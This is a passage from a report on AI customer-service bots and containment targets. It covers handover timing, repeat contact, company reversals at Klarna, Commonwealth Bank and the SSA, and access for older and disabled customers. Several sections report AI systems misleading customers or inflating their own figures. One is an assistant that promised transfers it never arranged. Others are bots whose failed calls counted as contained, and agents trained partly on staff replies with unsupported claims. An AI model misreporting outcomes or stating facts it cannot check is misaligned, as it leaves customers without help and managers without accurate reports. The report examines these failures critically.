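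Ratings from customers with other questions rose by 0.091 points and their chats became 1.8% shorter, apparently because workers with the AI's help switched away from these chats less often. These chats made up 94% of the total, so the average rating across all chats did not fall. This supports the argument that automation frees staff for harder cases, although the gain was small.

The AI finished only about a third of the eligible chats it started. Workers took over the rest, either on their own judgement or after a monitoring program detected frustration or a request the AI couldn't handle. The researchers matched each AI chat with one that a worker handled from start to finish, based on the topic and the tone of the first message.

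| How the chat went | Share of AI chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | No significant change | −0.858 |
| Escalated because the request was beyond the AI | 44% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Escalated because the customer was frustrated | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| A worker took over early | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |

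The paper reports changes in the logarithm of duration as percentages, which is misleading for large changes. The table converts them to actual percentage changes, so it shows a 48% fall in duration for contained chats instead of the paper's 64.6%.

Contained customers finished in about half the time and were no more likely to come back, yet their ratings fell almost as far as those of the frustrated customers. The paper's explanation is that customers disliked how the AI communicated, since the AI seems to have solved their problems about as often as a worker would. This is plausible, but some customers may have left without help and never returned, and only about one chat in six was rated.

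The matching also favours the AI slightly. By definition, the contained group leaves out chats in which the monitoring program detected frustration or a request the AI couldn't handle. The matched human chats probably include some that would have been left out if the AI had handled them. The unchanged repeat contact rate is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the AI did as well as a worker.

### Why late handovers did worse

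A transfer did not by itself make service worse. When the AI passed on a request it couldn't handle, customers waited longer but were as satisfied as those who had a worker throughout, and no more likely to return. These transfers came early in the chat, as did most of the takeovers that workers started themselves. The frustration alarm tended to go off later, after several unhelpful exchanges.

By then, the worker had to deal with the customer's anger as well as the original problem. Workers also put in less effort, though they showed just as much empathy. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about ten after other escalations, and were less likely to ask for information or follow up without prompting. The paper suggests that they saw these chats as hard to rescue.

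Alibaba's pay scheme may have contributed to the fall in ratings. Workers were paid by volume for eligible chats, without the quality bonus that applied to other chats, so they earned nothing extra for a long effort to win back an angry customer. But the difference in effort was only about one message per chat, which is probably too small to explain the whole fall.

Alibaba did not randomize the timing of handovers. Workers may have taken over the chats they thought they could save, and customers who became frustrated may have had harder problems than their first messages suggested. The evidence for early handover is therefore weaker than the evidence for the AI's overall effect. Still, the explanation is plausible, and a firm can act on it cheaply by offering customers a person after the first failed attempt instead of waiting for signs of anger.

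*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* cites a field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas in which AI assistance improved speed and customer sentiment in some chats but performed poorly when the firm had to recover from an earlier failure. Customers who arrive already frustrated by such a failure are good candidates for going straight to a person.

Alibaba could also have assigned the supervision to specialists, who might notice frustration sooner. But those specialists would spend their shifts mostly with angry customers, and the firm would probably lose the improvement in its other chats.

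### More containment with fewer repeat contacts

The strongest evidence that containment and service can improve together comes from the technology company T-Tech. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that answers questions about a referral programme, such as when a customer will receive the bonus for inviting a friend. For eight days, T-Tech randomly assigned customers to the new agent or to its existing scripted bot, with about 17,500 conversations in each group.

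| Measure | Scripted bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a person | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Customers asked for a person | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Average rating out of five | 4.45 | 4.38 |

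Staff time per customer also fell by 30%. The difference in ratings was not statistically significant, and only about one conversation in ten received a rating.

The fall in repeat contact is good evidence that the new agent was not just turning people away. Part of the gain was temporary, though, so a firm that checked only at 48 hours would have overestimated it. Between 48 hours and five days, another 10.9% of the new agent's customers came back, compared with 8.6% of the old bot's. Perhaps some had accepted an answer about when a bonus would arrive and returned when it didn't.

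Customers asked for a person in about 12% of the new agent's conversations, and about 19% of its conversations reached one. T-Tech could therefore have honoured every request, but these figures do not show whether it did. The control group used a bot that made errors in a quarter of reviewed conversations, so the test does not compare the agent with human staff.

### How T-Tech trained and checked its agent

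T-Tech trained the agent partly on old replies from its human staff. About a quarter of the factual claims in those replies weren't fully supported by the documents and customer records the agent could see. An agent that copied them would learn to state facts it couldn't check, so Stoianov and colleagues gave it credit only for covering claims it could have verified.

In training, the agent earned a reward for each answer. Let p be the share of its factual claims that the evidence it looked up supports, and c the share of the verified staff claims that its answer covers, adjusted for whether it addresses the customer's need. The core of the reward is

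p × (0.3 + 0.7c).

A fully supported answer that covers half of the points scores 1 × (0.3 + 0.35), or 0.65, while one that covers every point but has support for only 60% of its claims scores 0.6. The agent therefore scores higher by giving a shorter, accurate answer than a complete one with invented details.

The full formula adds as much as 0.2 for consulting the right documents and caps the total at 1. It then lowers the reward if the system breaks service rules, misses the customer's need or generates too much text. Separate checks limit the reward for inappropriate outcomes that have no text answer, which can include an unnecessary handover. But the formula gives no bonus for closing a conversation without involving a person.

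T-Tech used closure at a later stage, to choose between trained agents. It aimed to close as many conversations as possible without a person while keeping critical errors below 5% of the segments that experts reviewed. The reviewers did not know which system had produced each conversation, and an error counted only if at least three of five agreed on its category. The chosen agent's critical-error rate in the main test was 0.7%. The 5% limit is loose, since an agent could meet it while giving seriously wrong advice in almost one of every 20 reviewed segments.

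An earlier trial shows why T-Tech needed the error check, since two agents with similar containment rates made critical errors at different rates. One agent, trained to imitate a stronger model, closed 82.2% of conversations without a person, and the agent T-Tech eventually chose closed 84.4%. Reviewers found critical errors in 3.1% of the first agent's conversations and 0.9% of the second's.

Stoianov and colleagues track repeat contact separately because closure "does not necessarily mean resolution". A confident wrong answer can end a conversation just as a correct one can. An earlier T-Tech system counted a session as automated if the customer stopped replying, and treated any later message as a new session.

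### Automating less without blocking people

That earlier system is useful evidence because T-Tech compared it with human staff. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that proposes each step in a case, such as opening a form or sending a message. For steps that affect the customer, a second model estimates how likely a worker would be to approve. The system acts only if that likelihood is above a threshold. Otherwise, it hands the case to a worker, who continues from the same screen.

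T-Tech used a practical version of the handover rule, tuning the threshold so that workers would accept a target share of the approved steps, such as 90%. In a seven-day test with about 15,500 customers in each group, the system automated 45% of sessions (the containment rate) and cut staff time per customer from 227 seconds to 139. Workers who graded the outcomes without knowing which system had produced them found no significant difference in correctness.

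Airbnb tested whether its assistant could offer customers a person less often without reducing their access to one. In the old system, one AI model decided what to do and also wrote the reply, so it could tell a customer they would be transferred without arranging the transfer. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, in which one model decides whether to escalate and another writes the reply.

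Offers to connect the customer to a person fell from 9.56% of replies to 2.49%. The rate at which customers reached a person barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the new system was not blocking people. They are probably right that many of the old offers were unnecessary, but with about 1,300 customers in each group, the test could have missed a moderate fall in access.

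The share of replies that transferred customers who had asked for a person fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. Fewer customers may have asked, or the assistant may have refused more of them, and only a count of the requests can distinguish the two. The share of customers who solved their problem without staff rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the test was small and the increase was not statistically significant. A larger sample later showed a smaller but more reliable gain.

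### Why customers avoid a bot that may transfer them

Customers may ask for a person at the start because they expect the bot to fail and leave them in a queue. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) tested this choice in online experiments for *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*. Participants chose between waiting for a live agent who would always solve the problem and starting at once with a bot that might fail. If the bot failed, they had to wait for the live agent as well. Participants had to sit through some of their choices in real time, so a bad choice wasted their time.

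For example, the live agent might take 20 seconds to reach and another 20 to solve the problem. The bot takes 20 seconds, and if it fails, the participant then spends the same 40 seconds waiting for and talking to the live agent. If the bot succeeds half the time, both choices take an average of 40 seconds. If it succeeds three times in four, choosing the bot takes an average of 30 seconds, but many participants still chose the live agent.

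To find out why, Kagan and colleagues removed the labels and the uncertainty, so that participants compared a single stage with two certain ones. Someone who cared only about time would have chosen the two-stage option in about 5.5 of every 11 decisions, but participants chose it in about 4.4. They chose it even less often when the first stage might not work. Kagan and colleagues call this reluctance "gatekeeper aversion".

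Dislike of machines played a smaller part. When the two options worked the same way, participants were as likely to choose the bot as the human. But when waits were longer and the bot might fail, labeling it a chatbot made participants less likely to use it.

Telling participants the average total time for each option made them more willing to use the bot, by up to 20 percentage points when waits were longer. When waits were short, it also helped if the bot said it couldn't solve a problem instead of offering a wrong solution. Kagan and colleagues then used a model to estimate the effect of giving customers a slightly shorter wait for a person after the bot failed. Of the three changes, this one had the greatest potential to reduce staffing costs, and all three together could reduce them by up to 19.7% in a moderately busy centre.

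The waits in the experiments lasted no more than a minute or two, and participants had no real problem to solve, so the size of these effects may differ in practice. But the experiments suggest that a firm can raise containment by making it easier to reach a person after the bot fails, because customers then risk less by trying the bot. *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, the journal version of the paper, adds that a firm that ignores these reactions may invest too much or too little in the bot and staff.

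### When high containment goes with better service

T-Tech's results show that a firm can both raise containment and improve service, but its agent had a narrow job: answering questions about one programme from a small set of documents that T-Tech had checked and expanded. The agent could read customer records but not change them, and it passed cases to staff when they needed further action. A firm can infer little from that agent's 80% target about the right target for one that handles fraud or disputed refunds.

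The other systems also limit which cases the AI can handle alone. Borovkov and colleagues train separate models for different types of problem and require human approval for rare types until they have enough data. Airbnb sends safety-sensitive cases to a person regardless of its main model's output, and customers can ask for a person at any point.

A suitable case can still go wrong, so the AI also needs to hand over early, before the customer has sat through repeated failures.

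Finally, a firm has to track repeat contact and errors separately from containment, and for each type of case, because an average across all contacts could hide a decline in quality for one type for months. Borovkov and colleagues' system stops automating a type of case when any of several quality measures for it crosses a limit, and goes back to suggesting steps for workers to approve.

This monitoring has to continue after launch. Over four weeks in September and October 2026, T-Tech's referral agent closed between 84.4% and 87.8% of conversations without a person, more than in the test. But its average rating fell from 4.38 to about 4.1, and reviewers found errors in 12.1% of consultations, up from 9.3%. A manager who saw only the containment rate would have had no reason to check for either change. Stoianov and colleagues warn that the mix of customers and the review samples may have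 changed, so the agent did not necessarily get worse.

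## Consumer backlash and organisations that reversed course

A firm can see falling ratings and rising error counts in its own records, but outsiders have to judge its automation by customer polls, how often customers complain or call again, and whether the firm later changes its plans.

### What customers tell pollsters

In 2026, two California legislative committees collected survey results while considering a bill on access to human staff. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) says that "everybody hates" AI chatbots, which is a stronger claim than the surveys it cites support.

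According to the polling group Data for Progress, 70% of Americans find it "frustrating" to deal with automated phone systems instead of live staff. That wording covers old phone menus as well as AI, so the result is weak evidence of how people feel about chatbots.

In a 2024 survey of 594 consumers, which Ori Faran ran through his own company and reported in Forbes, 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Of that 81%, 12% would wait more than five minutes and 16% would wait 11 minutes or more. If these are separate groups, as seems likely because the second is larger, only about 23% of the whole sample would wait more than five minutes. The other 77% might well choose a bot over a ten-minute queue. The respondents had also mostly used weaker bots than those in service today.

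In the survey, 57% of respondents chose saving money or eliminating jobs as the main reason companies introduce AI assistants. Saving money is indeed the main attraction of containment for firms, but a bot bought for that reason can still be quick and accurate.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a white paper by the polling company Ipsos in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and 77% found chatbots frustrating. Two other results are better evidence of whether customers got help. In the same paper, 35% said chatbots solve their problems effectively, and 85% said they usually need a human to solve them. A firm that reports 80% containment would have to explain how that fits with the 85%. One possible explanation is that customers don't think of a balance check as a problem and remember only the contacts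 that went badly.

Customers can dislike a chatbot without getting worse results from it. At Alibaba, customers rated the AI lower but were no more likely to contact support again. A firm cannot judge whether its containment target is too high from a poll that covers only whether people like chatbots. It would learn more by asking its own customers whether their problem was solved, and asking again a week later.

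### Klarna's assistant and its return to hiring

Klarna, a Swedish payments company known for "buy now, pay later" loans, launched an AI assistant built on OpenAI's technology in early 2024. Fortune (2024) reported Klarna's claim that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. OpenAI's *Klarna* lists the results for the first month:

| Measure | Klarna's claim |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 2.3 million, two-thirds of its customer service chats |
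| Time to resolve a request | Under 2 minutes, down from 11 |
| Repeat inquiries | Down 25% |
| Customer satisfaction | Equal to that of human agents |
| Effect on profit in 2024 | An estimated gain of $40 million |

Klarna deserves some credit for reporting repeat inquiries, which many firms leave out. But the assistant probably got the easier questions, so the two times are not directly comparable. The two-thirds figure may not be a containment rate, because Klarna did not say how many of those conversations the assistant passed to staff.

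The figure of 700 staff is also hard to interpret. If each person worked 160 hours a month, 700 people would have about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations, far less than 11 minutes. Perhaps Klarna's staff handled several chats at once, or many of the assistant's conversations were very short.

Klarna's total workforce fell from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year, which the company attributed to not replacing people who left. Finextra reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reach 2,000. These totals are weak evidence about customer service, because Klarna outsources most of that work.

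In May 2025 Siemiatkowski changed his tone, saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", according to the trade site Outsource Accelerator. Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna thought it had gone too far and was hiring people again. CX Dive reported that Siemiatkowski also promised there would "be always a human if you want".

Klarna's hiring was more limited than the headlines suggested. The company was testing what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber-type" arrangement, in which people log in and work remotely. He hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna outsources, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. The new workers would therefore replace contractors, not the AI. In Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work*, a Klarna spokesperson calls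 the pilot "a small test" and denies that it signals a reversal.

It is unclear how much service had suffered. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle more complicated questions. Klarna said that satisfaction had not dropped. Both could be true, because most questions are simple and average satisfaction can hide a decline among the rest.

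In May 2025, Klarna said that response times had improved by 82% since launch and repeat issues had fallen by 25%. Both figures match its first-month claims, which included a fall from 11 minutes to two, or 82%. Klarna may have been repeating its early results, in which case the figures cannot show what happened to quality over the following year.

The savings are better documented. CX Dive reports that customer service cost Klarna $0.19 per transaction in early 2025, down from $0.32 two years earlier. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. CX Dive pointed out that customer service and operations still cost $50 million that quarter, up from $42 million a year before. But Klarna's active users had grown by 32% over that year, so the cost per user fell by about 10%.

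Klarna now pushes customers away from staff less hard, but it has kept expanding its use of AI. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which the board signed in February 2026, says that customers can ask the assistant for a human or request a callback on the website. Klarna also surveys customers after phone and chat contacts about whether the contact resolved their issue. On 17 November 2026 it gave a small group of users an AI assistant that can help with returns and bookings, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early* (2026).

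### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. They were among 90 planned job cuts, according to *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025). The bank told Cyber Daily that its technology was making it "easier and faster for customers to get help" (*CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash*, 2025).

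Commonwealth Bank said that its bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* calls this "an outright lie". Union members reported that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not share its call figures.

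On 21 August the bank withdrew the cuts. It told the news site Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 workers, who could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take redundancy. The union said managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

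The two sides' claims about call volumes could both be true. Suppose demand rose by 5,000 calls a week and the bot took 2,000 of them. The bank could say that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000, but staff would still have 3,000 more to answer than before. Like any deflection rate, the reduction depends on an estimate of how many calls staff would have received without the bot. To plan staffing, the bank needed the number of calls that still reached staff.

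Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. If all 45 people worked a 38-hour week, they worked 1,710 hours a week in total, and each call would have to take about 51 minutes for the bot to free that much time. At ten minutes a call, it would have freed about 333 hours, or roughly nine jobs. The bank may have had other reasons for some of the cuts, but anyone could have done this calculation when it announced them.

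The bank's mistake was to cut jobs based on a forecast, and the overtime was an early sign of it. Nothing in the dispute shows that the bot gave bad answers. Unlike the customers waiting in the queue, staff could see it and had a union that could take the bank to a tribunal.

### The US Social Security Administration's call statistics

In April 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, put an AI bot on its national helpline to reduce waiting times. KFF Health News reports that callers got canned replies unrelated to their questions. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, describes a couple whose problem was solved only after a senator's office stepped in.

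The SSA also changed the waiting times it publishes. Kathleen Romig, a former SSA official who now works at a left-leaning think tank, told KFF Health News that the old website had shown most callers waiting two hours for an answer. SSA commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency changed its figures to avoid discouraging people from calling, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). His concern is reasonable, because someone who sees a two-hour wait may not learn that the agency could call them back. But the new figures also made it harder for the public to see how long people waited.

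Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Social Security Administration's telephone figures, and the agency's Office of the Inspector General reviewed them in *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025). Both sides said the audit supported their position. The agency stressed in a press release, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), that the audit had confirmed its published figures. Fox News noted that the auditors made no recommendations. The average wait had fallen from 30 minutes in January 2025 to seven minutes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security report confirms drastic improvements despite Warren’s disbelief* (2025).

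Critics pointed to how the agency calculates its average wait time. If a caller immediately asks for a callback, the agency records a wait of zero. KFGO, a US radio station, reports that these callers waited an average of one hour and 51 minutes. Callers who stayed on the line waited 59 minutes on average, while the agency's official average was 15.9 minutes.

If the average covers only those two groups, the figures imply that about 73% of callers chose a callback. That share makes it possible to calculate how long the average caller took to reach a person.

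| Group | Implied share of callers | Wait in the official average | Time until they spoke to someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a callback | 73% | 0 minutes | 111 minutes |
| Stayed on the line | 27% | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| All callers | 100% | 15.9 minutes | 97 minutes |

The official average is a fair measure of time spent on hold, but not of how quickly people get help. It falls when more callers choose callbacks, even if nobody speaks to a person any sooner. Most people would still rather get a callback than wait on hold for an hour.

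The average also leaves out callers who hang up or get a busy signal, according to Briefly's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. It has the same weakness as a containment rate, because people who give up don't count against it. KFGO attributes the waits partly to more calls and fewer staff. In June 2025 the agency's field offices had 13% fewer staff than in October 2024. The average cannot show how much the bot helped, so the agency would have to publish how many calls the bot ended and how many of those callers rang back.

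The UK tax authority, HMRC, likewise responded to Members of Parliament's complaints about cut-off calls by saying that waits had fallen. An average wait based only on answered calls would exclude the callers who were cut off.

### Automation that makes staff faster

Some firms automate a lot of customer service work without making staff harder to reach. Advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens to send a customer a discount code, which took ten minutes. Now they type a request and an AI tool does the rest. The company's AI tools have cut the time to handle a case by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). Shoppers at its brands YSL Beauty and Kiehl's can also use AI to track orders and get answers.

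Handling time and containment are different measures, and the history of average handle time shows that a shorter case is not always better. But most of the time in the discount example was spent clicking through screens, which did nothing for the customer.

Faster staff also lower the best containment rate. In the earlier example with 1,000 contacts, a handover cost $6 and an error cost $24, so the bot should have kept 70% of contacts. If AI tools cut the cost of a handover by 64%, to $2.16, the bot should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below 91%, and so keep only the 500 easiest contacts, or 50%. If a firm adopts these tools but leaves its containment target at 70%, 200 customers who would be better off with a person will stay with the bot.

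### How common reversals are

News reports can make reversals in customer service look more common than they are. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) names Klarna and the carmaker Ford, and Information Age adds IBM, which rehired staff after automating much of its human resources work. Of these, only Klarna's case concerns customer service. These lists also leave out firms that kept their bots and had no trouble, because such cases are not newsworthy.

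Fortune cites an IBM survey that found only one in four AI projects delivers the promised return, and that firms expand even fewer. The survey covers AI across the whole business, not just customer service. Its results also do not show how many firms reversed course, because a firm may keep a disappointing bot if it has already let its experienced staff go. Others may bring back human agents even though the bot saved money, as Klarna did.

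Whether an organisation reverses course also depends on who can force it to. Commonwealth Bank faced a union and a tribunal, and Klarna worried about its brand. People who depend on Social Security cannot take their pensions elsewhere, and many customers of a monopoly cannot switch either. An organisation whose customers cannot leave can keep an excessive target for years, so the lack of a public reversal is weak evidence that its customers are getting help.

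## Checking who is shut out: older, disabled and vulnerable customers

A firm can have a high average containment rate even though some of its customers cannot use the automated system. These customers rarely force the firm to reverse its policy publicly, because they are a small share of all customers and many give up without complaining.

### How customers who give up raise the average

Suppose 1,000 people call a bank whose phone menu takes spoken requests. The software recognizes what 950 of them say. It contains 665 of those calls, or 70%, and transfers the rest to staff. The other 50 callers have impaired speech that the software cannot recognize. They each hear three prompts to repeat the request, then hang up.

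The bank logs those 50 calls as contained, so it reports a containment rate of 71.5%. If it put all 50 callers through to staff, the rate would fall to 66.5%, and a manager with a 70% target would miss it.

Other measures also hide the problem. If 133 of the 665 callers ring back within seven days, their repeat contact rate is 20%. The 50 don't ring back, because they expect the menu to fail them again, so including them lowers the rate to 18.6%. They may also be missing from the request-honoured rate, since software that fails to recognise the word "agent" won't log the request.

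People who can't start a conversation don't appear in any of these figures. If the bank closed its phone line and moved everything to an app, customers without a smartphone would no longer appear in its data.

Each barrier affects some channels more than others, so no single channel works for everyone.

| Barrier | What fails | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| No internet or smartphone | Chatbots, apps, help pages, and phone lines that send callers to a website | A phone line with staff, letters, a branch |
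| Speech that software misreads | Voice menus | Keypad choices, text chat, a person |
| Deafness | Phone calls and voice assistants | Text chat with staff, a sign-language interpreter on video |
| Sight loss | Apps and chat windows that don't work with a screen reader | Phone calls, including voice menus; large print, audio or braille |
| Cognitive impairment | Passwords, long menus and short time limits | A patient worker, or a helper the customer has authorised |
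| Limited language skills | Menus and help pages in one language | Chat in the customer's own language, an interpreter |
| Mental illness | Different channels for different people; for some, the phone | A choice of channels, with the same specialists behind each |
| Bereavement, fraud or debt | Chatbots that lack the authority to act | A direct route to trained staff |

### Customers without internet or a smartphone

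Most older people use the internet, but they still make up the majority of those who don't. *Digital Done Right* (2026), a report by the older people's charity Age UK, estimates that 13% of people aged 65 and over in England, or 1.4 million, never go online. The share rises from 5% at ages 65 to 74 to 19% at 75 to 84 and 29% at 85 and over. Another 25% of over-65s go online but do little there. Only 31% of these limited users bank online, and two-thirds have help going online at least some of the time.

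An app excludes more people than a website does. According to Age UK's *Offline overlooked*, 2.1 million people aged 65 and over in the UK don't use the internet, but 4.3 million don't use a smartphone. About 1.6 million have no mobile phone at all, so a security code sent by text won't reach them.

Income matters as well as age. Age UK's *One in three (31%) over 60s say life is harder* (2025) reports that 52% of older people in the most deprived fifth of England use the internet every day, compared with 80% in the least deprived fifth.

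Some older customers will still need the phone, even as internet access spreads. Ofcom's *A demographic deep dive into internet adoption* shows that the share of people aged 75 and over without home internet fell from 47% in 2019 to 22% in 2024. But the decline may have slowed. ISPreview's *Ofcom Find 6 Percent of All UK Adults Still Do Not Have* (2026) reports that 6% of all UK adults lacked home internet in 2026, the same as a year earlier. Age UK also expects some people who manage well online now to stop coping as they get older, because remembering passwords and using a touchscreen become harder.

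The phone helps these customers only if it leads to a person. One woman told Age UK that when she called for help in an emergency, the line directed her to a website, and the alternative was a very long hold.

Help from relatives can further hide the problem. According to ISPreview, 42% of people without home internet told Ofcom they had asked someone else to do something online for them. When a nephew does his aunt's banking through the chatbot, the firm counts her as a successful digital customer. Age UK warns that not everyone has such a helper, and that some people have to rely on someone who may not act in their best interests.

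### Speech that software misreads

Speech recognition works well for many older English speakers but can work poorly for older Chinese speakers. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven systems, which got between 0.2% and 2.9% of words wrong for English speakers aged 50 and over, and between 18.6% and 52.6% of characters wrong for older Chinese speakers. Human listeners averaged a 4.7% error rate across all the recordings, so staff could probably have understood most of these speakers.

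"Aged 50 and over" is a broad group, and speech recognition may be much less accurate for its oldest members. *WildElder* (2025), a study of Chinese speech, found that accuracy was fairly stable from ages 70 to 85 and fell sharply after that. But a firm should be careful with small differences between age groups. In one data set that *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) examined, people aged 31 to 45 had the highest error rate. The paper finds no good reason why this group would do worst and attributes the result to poorly balanced test groups.

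The gaps are much larger for people with impaired speech. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on people with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles or nerves used in speaking. For mild cases, the best services got 1% to 2% of words wrong. For severe cases, every service got more than 51% wrong. The study had only eight speakers, four of them with severe dysarthria. They wore headset microphones, so error rates would probably be higher on an ordinary phone line.

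Training speech recognisers on impaired speech helps a great deal. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) trained a public recogniser on about 950 hours of speech from people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and stroke, then tested it on 124 new speakers. They grouped these speakers by how poorly another recogniser, OpenAI's Whisper, transcribed their speech. The table gives the share of characters that the trained system got wrong in sentences it had not seen in training.

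| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5% to 15% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% to 30% | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% or more | 51.9% | 30.6% |

The people whom the software understood worst gained most, but it still transcribed almost a third of their characters wrongly. With new speakers, the system did much better on sentences that had appeared in its training, getting 2.6% of characters wrong instead of 6.4%. A phone menu that expects a few fixed phrases could therefore become far more usable for people with impaired speech if its supplier trained it on such speakers saying those phrases.

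Nguyen and colleagues also tried several changes that made no difference on average but worsened results for slow or severely affected speakers. A firm that checks only average results after updating its voice menu could make the menu worse for these callers without noticing.

People who stutter may repeat a sound, stretch it or be unable to get it out, and Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) say in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* that mainstream speech recognition performs poorly for them. Of the 228 papers on stuttering and speech technology they reviewed, fewer than 20% reported working with people who stutter or with speech therapists. Therapists want the software to write down every repetition, while people who stutter generally want it to write down what they meant to say, which is also what a customer-service system needs.

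Voice menus that ask for very short answers can be hard for anyone to use. The speech recognition systems that Tay and colleagues tested got between 38.7% and 73.9% of words wrong in English recordings of fewer than six words. A menu that accepts only five possible answers should do better, but a keypad option avoids the problem.

### Deafness and sight loss

Deaf customers often cannot use the phone. DeVries, Okosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* that voice assistants are also largely inaccessible to deaf people who speak, because the software misinterprets their speech. They compared three ways of giving commands to an Amazon device: speaking to it, speaking to a trained person who repeated the words, and choosing from suggestions on a touchscreen. They found no significant difference between touch and either form of speech,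 so touch is a reasonable alternative but not clearly a better one.

Text chat suits many deaf customers as long as they can reach a person in the same chat. If the bot can escalate only by asking customers to call, deaf customers have no way to reach a person, though the firm's log may still show a transfer.

A voice menu may work well for blind customers, while an app with unlabelled buttons is useless with a screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud. In Age UK's report, 8% of the older people who stay offline say their eyesight is not good enough. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, found in its review of customer support, *Consumer support outcome* (2025), that some firms had made their websites meet accessibility standards and offered documents in large print, audio or braille.

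### Cognitive impairment and limited language skills

In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. The speech recognition software Whisper made significantly more errors for people with dementia than for people with normal cognition, but not for people with mild impairment. The gap was smaller with the larger of the two versions they tested. Both can run on a laptop, so bigger systems may narrow it further. But the study left out people with the most severe impairment, and participants only had to read a sentence aloud, which is easier than explaining a problem.

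A voice system that recognizes speech accurately can still fail customers if it cuts them off too soon. Cohn and colleagues note that voice interfaces often accept an answer only within a set time, so they interrupt people who speak slowly. A firm can fix this cheaply by lengthening the time limit.

Customers with limited English may be unable to get help even if they have a phone and an internet connection. Ofcom's *Digital adoption and digital disadvantage today* argues that many barriers now arise once people are online, and lists people with limited English among those at risk. The trade site DIGIT reports that non-English speakers relied on family or friends for banking and government forms.

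Automation could help these customers more than most, since a language model can chat in many languages at any hour. Automated speech systems are less reliable, especially when people mix languages. In Tay and colleagues' tests on Korean mixed with English, the best system had an error rate of 9.4%, but another's exceeded 200% because it added so many words that nobody had said. Whatever the channel, a firm should reply in the language the customer used, as required by Spain's new customer-service law (BOE, *Ley 10/2025*, 2025).

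### Mental illness and customers in a crisis

The Lending Standards Board's *Online Support for Money Worries* (2025) lists poor memory, difficulty concentrating, anxiety and changing moods as things that make it harder to get help from a financial firm. These problems can make some channels harder to use than others. A customer who cannot concentrate may lose track of a long phone menu but manage a chat that she can reread. Another may be too anxious to phone a stranger about a debt.

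Customers don't always choose what helps them. BenefitsPRO's *Chatbots can up anxiety in already fraught situations* (2019) describes a Harvard Business School paper on people with worries about money or health. Most chose a chatbot over a person, although a chatbot's reply could make them more anxious. That research predates today's chatbots, but it is a good reason to let customers switch to a person after choosing the bot.

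A crisis can make anyone vulnerable, including healthy customers with good digital skills. A widow closing her husband's account may need someone to accept a document the bot does not recognise. A customer who has just lost money to fraud needs someone who can freeze the account, and every exchange with a bot gives the thief more time.

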